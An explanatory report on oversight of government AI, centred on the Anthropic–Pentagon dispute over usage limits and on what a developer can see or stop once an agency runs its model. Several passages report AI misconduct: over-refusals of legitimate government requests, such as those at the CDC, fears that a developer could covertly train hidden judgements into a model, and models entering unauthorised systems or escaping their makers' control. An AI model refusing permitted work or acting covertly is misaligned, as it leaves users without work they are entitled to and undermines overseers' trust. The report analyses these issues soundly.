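# Public oversight of government AI use: can a developer stand in for lawful oversight bodies?

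## What does it mean to oversee a government's use of AI?

Public oversight of government AI means that institutions outside an agency find out how the agency uses AI models, judge that use and bring about consequences when it goes wrong. Agencies now use these models in intelligence, defence, policing and benefit payments. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as "high-impact", according to Nicholas Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026).

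Legislatures, auditors and courts oversaw government use of wiretaps and databases long before chatbots existed. Powerful AI models complicate this oversight because private companies train them, understand them better than most officials do, and can attach conditions to their sale. The company that builds a model (the developer) might therefore seem well placed to oversee the government department, force or service that uses it (the agency). Whether the developer could replace the public bodies depends on what oversight involves, and people use the word for several quite different activities.

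### A system that produces names

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe (2026) describes an imaginary system that pools information the government lawfully holds: records people have filed with different agencies, such as mortgage applications, along with purchased data, intelligence material, public web pages and footage from public security cameras. The system searches it all for signs of crime. In O'Keefe's version, it also obtains warrants and decides whether to recommend a prosecution. A simpler version is enough for most purposes. In this version, a police agency runs the system, which gives investigators a list of people to look into, and the investigators handle the rest of the case.

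O'Keefe thinks such a system would probably turn up thousands of unnoticed crimes. He worries that a malicious government could run it against its political opponents and leave its allies alone. The courts would offer limited protection afterwards, because defendants have a hard time proving that prosecutors singled them out. Every person on the system's list may really have broken some law, and every case file may be in order. The abuse would lie in who is missing from the list and what instructions produced it, so someone who checks the cases one at a time could easily miss it.

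Governments could always pursue their enemies selectively, but needing many people to do it partly held them back. O'Keefe points out that soldiers and civil servants have reasons to resist, because they have their own values and an independent duty to obey the law. If AI replaces most of the analysts, that internal check weakens and outsiders have more to do.

### Explaining conduct to someone who can act on the answer

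*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, gives a useful account of what those outsiders must be able to do. Bovens complained that "accountability" had become a word nobody could be against, and he proposed a narrow definition to replace the vague one. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

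In the example, the actor is the police agency, and the forum might be a parliamentary committee, a court or an audit office. The agency would have to tell the committee what data went into the system, what the investigators asked of it, and why. The committee could question the agency further, for example about why so few names come from the governing party, and conclude that the agency had acted improperly. It would then have to be possible for the agency to face consequences.

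Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires that last element. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens argues that the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody imposes them, distinguishes accountability from the non-committal provision of information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries get people redress without the power to formally punish anyone. A consequence can be a fine, a minister's resignation, a veto over the decision, or just having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The forum need not impose the consequence itself. Audit offices usually cannot enforce their recommendations, so parliament puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the head of the agency. Even a very good audit office will therefore achieve little if parliament ignores its reports.

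Publishing information does not meet the definition. Anyone can learn from the federal inventory that a use of AI exists, but a listing does not by itself bring the agency before a forum that can question it. Bovens treats openness as a precondition of accountability because it may give the forum information to work with.

He also distinguishes accountability, which looks back at conduct, from control, which includes orders and laws that steer conduct in advance. He admits that the line is thin in practice, because officials who expect hard questions adjust their plans, and some parliaments make ministers defend a position before they leave to negotiate in Brussels. Prior approval, a rule that a use may not begin until a body outside the agency has consented, has elements of both. O'Keefe wants Congress to have such a power over the uses of AI most prone to abuse. An agency that must justify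 a planned system to legislators who can refuse it is explaining itself to a forum, as accountability requires, but before it acts.

Bovens counts journalists and an official's own superior as forums, and he allows that the duty to explain may come from a contract, so his definition leaves room for a company. Public oversight needs a narrower definition. An oversight body is an institution that is outside the agency's chain of command, or legally protected from it, and that can demand an account of the agency's conduct, judge it and bring about consequences. The police chief may be a demanding forum for the investigators but is not an oversight body for the police, because the chief is part of the chain of command.

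### How a model reaches an agency

Any forum that oversees a large organisation faces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot work out who should answer for it. AI adds more contributors. The developer trains the model. The agency may buy access from the developer, from a cloud company that runs the model on its own servers, or from a contractor that builds the model into a larger product. Someone at the agency or the contractor then connects the databases, writes the standing instructions and decides which staff may log in. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, the agency may never deal with the developer.

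The decisions about whom to look for and whether to merge mortgage records with camera footage come late in that sequence, and the developer may have had no part in either. It therefore makes sense to hold the agency accountable for the list, even if a committee would also want to hear from the developer's engineers.

The developer does have a usage policy, which sets the contractual terms on what a customer may do with its model. A policy could, for example, forbid customers to use the model for mass surveillance. Governments may instead want an "any lawful use" clause, which lets them use the model for any purpose the law permits. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a dispute with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) over such limits. According to O'Keefe, it is unsettled exactly what these clauses mean and who gets to decide. The wording matters a great deal for the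 list of names, because the government obtained everything that went into it lawfully. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the developer could object only if the finished system broke a law that none of its parts had broken. A stricter policy would give the developer better grounds to object, but only if it found out that the system existed.

### Approving outputs, testing models and regulating companies

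"Human oversight" of AI often means that a person approves a system's outputs before a government agency acts on them. For example, an investigator might read each name the system flags and decide whether to open a file. This can catch mistakes, and skipping it would be reckless. But the investigator works for the agency, follows its orders and sees one name at a time. If the agency's leaders were using the system to target the opposition, conscientious investigators could approve many names, each on good grounds, without hindering that plan.

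Safety testing examines how a model behaves, including how accurate its answers are, whether it will help somebody make a weapon, and whether it breaks into computers it wasn't told to access. Testers can do much of this before any agency buys the model. Their results matter for the example because a model that mixes up people with similar names would put innocent people on the list. But the results don't show whether the agency should have made the list. An agency can use the same model, with the same test scores, to search for tax fraud in the whole population or only among the members of one party.

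People can mistake regulation of AI developers for oversight of the state, because both involve auditors and official announcements. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI), which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording of its four commitments. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended; have an internal team check that the monitoring works; bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to check the same thing; and designate an independent committee of its board to receive the reports.

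These promises are voluntary, and the accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it creates no common government-appointed auditor. At a later meeting, on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of 2026, and they will aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

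Even if the companies keep every promise, all four commitments cover only how a company handles its own models, and the reports go to the company's own board. An auditor could truthfully certify that a model never enters systems it isn't authorised to use, but that finding would have no bearing on the police agency's list, because there the model does exactly what its user wants. A later demand from the administration has the same limit because it also applies only to companies. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported in October that the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force, had told AI companies to report incidents. The accord also leaves out some companies that matter for government work. The chief executive of Microsoft, the founder of Amazon and two executives of the defence contractor Palantir attended the White House meeting but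 did not sign, and firms like theirs often act as intermediaries between a developer and an agency.

The accord deals with a different risk, that of models running out of their makers' control, so none of this is a fault in it. The confusion comes when people assume it covers more. On the day of the signing, the administration also unveiled America.gov, an AI chatbot meant to help Americans navigate government services, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord's auditors have no say over how the government runs that chatbot or what it does with people's questions. Trump told reporters the same afternoon that, besides the companies' self-regulation, the country "automatically" had regulation through the Department of Justice and the FBI. Those agencies can investigate a company, but they are also the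 kind that might want a list of names.

### The public bodies

Several kinds of institution can call an agency to account for its own use of AI, and they come in at different moments.

- Legislative committees question ministers and officials, call for documents and publish reports. They mostly act after a use has begun, though the legislature behind them can act beforehand by withholding money or passing a law.
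- Audit offices examine how an agency spent its money and whether its programmes work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) does this for the US Congress. Most audits come after the fact, some while a programme is running.
- Inspectors general are statutory watchdogs inside US agencies. They audit and investigate during a use or after it, and report both to the head of the agency and to Congress.
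- Courts act before a use where the law demands a warrant. Otherwise they wait until somebody with a legal grievance brings a case. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind, because judges work from detailed standards.
- Intelligence reviewers are the committees, commissioners and tribunals that may see secret work. Depending on the country, they approve surveillance in advance, inspect it while it goes on or hear complaints later.
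- Data protection authorities enforce the rules on personal data. Many can advise on risky processing before it starts and investigate or halt it afterwards, but national security often lies outside their remit, and the United States has no general federal authority of this type.

Most oversight bodies would review the list of names late, if at all. The government already has the data, so the agency may need no warrant to search it. People on the list do not know they are on it until an investigator arrives, and people the system passed over have no reason to complain. Each body also applies its own criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. An auditor could find the system cheap and accurate, and a judge could find each resulting search lawful, without either of them asking whom the government had left out.

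### Authority, expertise and access

A body with "oversight" in its title may still be unable to oversee a particular deployment. Whether it can depends on its authority, expertise and access, each of which corresponds to something that Bovens's forum has to do.

Authority is the legal right to demand information, reach findings and bring about consequences. A newspaper with a good data team and a leaked copy of the police agency's instructions understands the system and has seen the evidence, and its story may do damage. But it has no authority over the agency, so the agency can decline to answer its questions and carry on as before.

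Expertise is the technical, legal and operational knowledge to understand what a system did and whether that was proper. Caputo argues that nobody can meaningfully review or sanction government action that they cannot understand or trace to a responsible official. He cites Justice John Paul Stevens, who said during the Supreme Court's deliberations in *Chevron*, a technical dispute about emissions, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Stevens had all the authority a judge can have, but he still deferred when he was confused. A committee with all of the police agency's records could likewise be unable to tell whether the shortage of names from the governing party came from the instructions, gaps in the data or a real difference in behaviour, and it would probably defer to the agency too.

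Access is the practical ability to see the system, its records and the people who use it. Without it, an overseer can judge only the agency's description of what it did. Access depends heavily on logs, the stored records of prompts, outputs, tool actions, users and model versions. If the agency keeps no logs, an overseer can't obtain them even with a subpoena. Secrecy can also block access, which is why O'Keefe, who wants Congress to have its own AI research office, would give that office secure computers and staff with security clearances.

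More of one does not make up for the lack of another. Extra engineers do not help an auditor who is not allowed into the building. An oversight body that has all three for a given deployment can oversee that deployment, but perhaps no other. For example, an inspector general's office that can understand a list of suspects may have nobody who can understand military targeting software. Bodies can also combine their strengths, as when auditors with technical staff report to a committee that can compel testimony, but this works only if the auditors are allowed to tell the committee what they found.

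The test sets only a minimum, because a capable overseer may still choose to do nothing. O'Keefe himself doubts that better resources would wake Congress from "its current slumber". A developer that offers to oversee its government customers must meet the same minimum. It knows its model well, though it may know much less about police work. It is far less clear what the developer can see once the agency has the model, or what right it would have to act on what it sees.

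## How did a company and the Pentagon come to argue over the limits of military AI?

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and for most of that time the Pentagon worked under Anthropic's limits without complaint. The dispute began when the Pentagon decided that AI suppliers should no longer set such limits. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of two lawsuits that Anthropic brought, gives the fullest account. Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, but the two sides agreed on most of the facts she set out.

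### The limits the Pentagon had accepted

From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers, through the company's commercial partners. The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in the other lawsuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), gives as an example of autonomous warfare a system that, without human involvement, identifies a military target, determines that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the weapon.

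The Pentagon knew about these limits when it expanded its work with Anthropic. It vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later, Anthropic and the government's purchasing agency announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

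That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made this demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. The order came under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Until then, Anthropic had been negotiating over one platform. After the memo, any concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to department policy, and other suppliers could have asked for the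 same.

### From negotiation to ultimatum

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses over the winter with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Lin described their private negotiations as consistently respectful. Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published an essay that called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies", and news reports quoted Hegseth saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

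A military operation made the dispute worse. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the D.C. court identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael said that an Anthropic executive had spoken to a software vendor that supports the military and questioned Claude's use in the operation. The record in Lin's court does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, thought the operation was wrong, or had some other worry. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael later wrote that the existing contract "clearly permitted" the use. Even so, defence officials began to ask whether they could rely on Claude in the middle of an operation.

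Hegseth met Amodei and his colleagues on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, gave the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them would ever hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of sensitive purchases, and would stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin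 later found it hard to see how the same company could be both a threat to national security and essential to it.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon at about the same time.

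The formal documents came after the announcements. Michael's four-page memo explaining the risk is dated 2 March, and Hegseth's determinations are dated 3 March. Anthropic received the notices on 4 March, the same day Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract that "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

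### Who each side says should decide

An "any lawful use" clause removes only limits stricter than the law, and the Pentagon thinks a supplier should not set such limits. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth said the company wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and that the commander-in-chief and the American people should make those decisions, "not unelected tech executives".

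The Pentagon also argues on practical grounds that commanders need to know before an operation starts that their software will do what they ask. The phrase "mass surveillance" has no obvious boundary, and a disagreement over whether it covers some task could arise at a critical moment. The Pentagon also worried that Anthropic could train its own moral and policy judgements into a future model without telling anyone, in which case even a contract with no restrictions would be little help. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a "mission-critical AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses" of its product.

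Anthropic responds that it never asked to make military decisions. In a statement, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of Claude on a case-by-case basis. In his emails, he based the two restrictions on what Anthropic knew about its own models, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be.

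Anthropic's case on surveillance was also partly technical, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Anthropic mainly argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". The police agency's list of names is an example, since legislators may never have considered a machine searching so many lawfully held records together. Anthropic could add that a supplier's refusal binds only the supplier. The Pentagon could buy from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

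Both positions are serious, but each has a weak point. The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for about two years and gave Anthropic high security clearances during that time, and Lin's record shows no step by Anthropic to stop an operation. Switching suppliers is also slower than Anthropic's argument suggests. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, so a sudden disagreement could have left it relying on a company it no longer trusted.

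Anthropic's two limits also need separate defences. A developer that has tested its model is well placed to say that the model makes too many mistakes to choose targets, and this objection would disappear if later models became reliable enough. But an AI company has no special standing to say whether surveillance law has fallen behind, and a more capable model would make that concern stronger.

Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. An exception makes a rule more flexible, so Anthropic may well have seen this as a concession, but Michael's memo described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond the usage policy itself. Still, Michael's worry is understandable. Commanders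 know in advance what a flat ban forbids them to do with the model, but if they had to phone for an exception, a company would be judging a particular operation while it was under way.

### Two lawsuits over two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (the Supply Chain Act). Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the Supply Chain Act. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one before Lin in California, where it also challenged Trump's and Hegseth's orders.

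The courts' first rulings differed. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the actions challenged in her court, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military procurement during an active conflict.

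### The California ruling

Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, or "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it. Lin held that this applies to hidden attacks, such as malicious code, and not to a company openly insisting on contract terms. The government had by then stopped defending Michael's original claim that Anthropic could disable Claude mid-operation, and argued instead that it no longer trusted Anthropic not to tamper with future models. Lin replied that many defence software suppliers could tamper with their products if they wanted to, and that Anthropic stood out only because it had asked questions and criticised the Pentagon's terms in public.

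Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped safeguards set by Congress and the Pentagon. Before designating a supplier, the secretary must determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must tell congressional committees which ones he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters without that explanation. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said that a reorganisation had given his office the job, but Lin found no sign that anyone had changed the rules.

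The law had given Congress a way to examine the Pentagon's reasoning, but the committees received letters that gave notice of the decision without the information they needed to question it. Lin noted that the committees had not asked for more.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment protects, and by denying it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo as a reason the risk had grown. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering military contractors to cut all ties with the company. Anthropic lost one significant claim, that Trump's order exceeded the president's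 constitutional powers. Lin set aside the section 3252 designation and permanently barred the agencies from carrying out the measures she had found unlawful.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The Supply Chain Act uses wider language than section 3252. It covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt or manipulate how it functions.

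The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that it implies bad intent. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority disagreed and read the law as covering what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever its reasons. On this reading, Anthropic engages in manipulation by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that the company acted with "noble intentions", a phrase quoted by RedState, but thought this made no legal difference.

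The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fears. Claude had refused requests from government users more than once, and the overseas operation had left officials unsure whether the model would perform as they needed. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". This is consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic could not alter a model after delivering it, because training happens before delivery.

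The past refusals show that Anthropic's training can get in a government user's way, but they are weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in combat. In the one example Lin describes, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) also notes that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the majority relied on.

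Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the Supply Chain Act to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and did not mean it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

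Her objection is strong because almost every software company decides what its product will and won't do. If any such decision counts as manipulation, the definition could cover most of the Pentagon's software suppliers. The statute also requires the secretary to find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. How much these requirements protect suppliers depends on how closely judges check the secretary's findings, and the majority accepted Hegseth's.

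### Where the rulings conflict

The D.C. Circuit said that its decision and Lin's could both stand. This is plausible as far as the statutes go, since an honest company could be "any person" without being "an adversary". The two courts' statements about the government's motive are harder to reconcile.

Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its views on AI policy. The courts reviewed different measures. Lin's case included Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which were much harder to explain as procurement decisions. But Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* describes the two rulings as resting on the same facts and record.

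The government's best evidence about motive is the timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, but the administration acted only after the company refused to give up the two restrictions. Lin answered that the restrictions were not new either. Nobody in the government had raised a supply chain concern until the dispute became public, and the penalties came the day after Amodei's statement. She also pointed to the government's claim in a filing that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. If the Pentagon believed that, signing the contract would not have removed the risk, so it is odd that Michael was still trying to reach an agreement on 4 March.

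The courts also disagreed about procedure. Lin held that the Pentagon should have heard from Anthropic before acting, because the Pentagon had not shown that an emergency prevented this. Hegseth had invoked an exception in the Supply Chain Act that lets the secretary delay notice when an urgent national security interest requires it. The D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that Anthropic received prompt notice and could contest the exclusion afterwards. According to Mondaq, the court treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the Act's advance procedures as harmless.

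### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either before the same three judges or before the full court (en banc). In its petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic said the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Some outside lawyers also criticized the ruling. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the judges had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower meaning.

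The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

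In California, the government had appealed Lin's temporary order in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. There had been no further action in the case after her permanent injunction, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, published in October. Anthropic has therefore defeated one designation but remains subject to the other. The Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems and tell contractors not to use it in Pentagon work, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's order that they stop dealing with Anthropic altogether.

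The wider relationship between Anthropic and the government never broke down completely. In April, Amodei held talks at the White House about working together on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Around the same time, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

### The question the courts did not have to answer

Both cases were about how the government may treat a supplier. Lin protected Anthropic's right to criticise the Pentagon and refuse its terms without retaliation, but she also wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Even if her ruling had been the only one, the Pentagon could have bought a model from a company that accepted "any lawful use" and used it for the purposes Anthropic had refused to allow. Anthropic would have kept its principles and its other customers, but it would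 have had no say over what the Pentagon did next.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose model might refuse an order. The judges did not need to decide whether any particular surveillance programme or autonomous weapon would be lawful, or which institution should find out how the Pentagon was using one. Hegseth's position makes the second question more pressing, because if the law is to be the only limit on military AI, somebody outside the Pentagon has to be able to tell when the military has broken it. If an analyst asked a model to search commercially purchased records for Americans who attended a protest, neither ruling would require the Pentagon to tell a court, a congressional committee or an inspector general.

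## What can a developer see and stop once a government runs its model?

If that analyst had used Claude Gov on the Pentagon's own systems, Anthropic would not have known about the search either. What a developer can see depends mostly on whose computers run the model, and agencies get their models in several ways.

### Whose computers run the model

In the simplest arrangement, officials use the developer's own service. Their prompts and the model's answers pass through servers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can record and screen prompts, block answers, close the account or replace the model.

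The agency may instead use the model through a cloud company whose servers meet the government's security rules (a government cloud) or through a contractor's product (a partner platform). On a classified network, the agency or its contractor runs a copy of the model on computers with no link to the public internet.

| Route | Who holds the logs | Who can change the model | Who can cut off service |
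|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer, plus the agency if it keeps copies | The developer | The developer or the agency |
| Government cloud | The cloud company and the agency | The developer makes new versions; the cloud company and the agency decide when to install them | The cloud company or the agency; the developer only through its contract with the cloud company |
| Partner platform | The partner and the agency | The developer makes new versions; the partner installs them and writes the instructions around them | The partner or the agency; the developer only by ending the partner's licence |
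| Classified network | The agency and its cleared contractors | The developer trains replacements; the agency tests and approves them | The agency or its contractor |

These are the usual arrangements, and a contract can change them. A developer may promise not to keep an agency's prompts, or an agency may agree to share its logs. Routes can also overlap. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) describes how the Pentagon ran Claude on classified networks through the contractor Palantir's Maven Smart System. She cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets there for the US campaign in Iran. Both a contractor and a closed network stood between Anthropic and the people typing the prompts. If an agency downloads an open-weight model, it needs nothing more from the developer, who can't see or stop what the agency does with it.

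The state can also use a developer's control over a service for its own ends, by ordering the developer to shut users out. Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two of its models by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees.

### What Anthropic could see of Claude Gov

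According to undisputed findings by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's part in a deployment ended when it supplied the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. After that, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model, read the Pentagon's prompts, or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Its usage policy was "a purely contractual limit" that it had no technical means of enforcing. Claude Gov included a monitoring tool that recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the tool could not block anything.

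Most of this evidence came from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business and had an interest in the outcome. But the Pentagon controls the networks and could have contradicted him if he was wrong. Instead, its lawyers relied on his description of how the Pentagon tests new models.

These facts helped Anthropic in court, because a company that can't reach a model can't sabotage it in the middle of an operation. But they also weaken the case that Anthropic could supervise the Pentagon. If an analyst had broken the ban on mass surveillance of Americans, the system would not have alerted the company.

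Anthropic could still hear about uses indirectly. Media reports summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identify Palantir as the vendor it questioned about Claude's role in the Maduro operation. Anthropic could not read the prompts, so it must have learned of that role some other way. Finding out like this is haphazard, and a developer that cannot see how an agency uses its model has to ask. In this case, the Pentagon treated Anthropic's questions as a reason for distrust.

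### Training a model to refuse

The D.C. Circuit also told the parties to address whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after the models, or updates to them, are delivered", according to the law firm Jones Walker. The firm expected the Pentagon's technical argument to fail if the judges read the record as Lin had. Instead, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note, the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

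Training gives a developer influence on every route, including a classified network, because the trained behaviour is part of the model. The D.C. Circuit described two forms of this influence. Anthropic has stopped Claude from doing specific tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude on a "constitution", a document of general principles, which Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said includes respect for "individual privacy and political freedom".

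Refusals work best when the request itself reveals the harm. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, so a model can refuse without knowing much about the user. Refusals work less well when the same request may be proper or improper depending on who makes it and why. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were mistakes of this kind. A stricter model would make more of these mistakes, while a user with bad intentions could often leave out the suspicious details.

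Customers may also reject a model that refuses too much. In his January memo on AI strategy, Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this to cover technical restrictions as well as contract terms. She also reported in March that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had proposed a clause forbidding AI systems from refusing government requests because of a supplier's own policies.

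### Sending a new version

The D.C. Circuit majority noted that Anthropic reshapes Claude each time it trains a new version. The Pentagon could avoid that influence by keeping an old model, but the majority wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that the Pentagon's concern remained even without a kill switch, because "the model is unpredictable". The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

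The California record shows that a developer can do little with an update on its own. Anthropic has to train a complete replacement for a deployed Claude model, because it cannot patch one the way a software company patches an operating system. The Pentagon and its cloud providers then test the new model on prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to feedback. If the Pentagon dislikes the new version, it can decline to install it.

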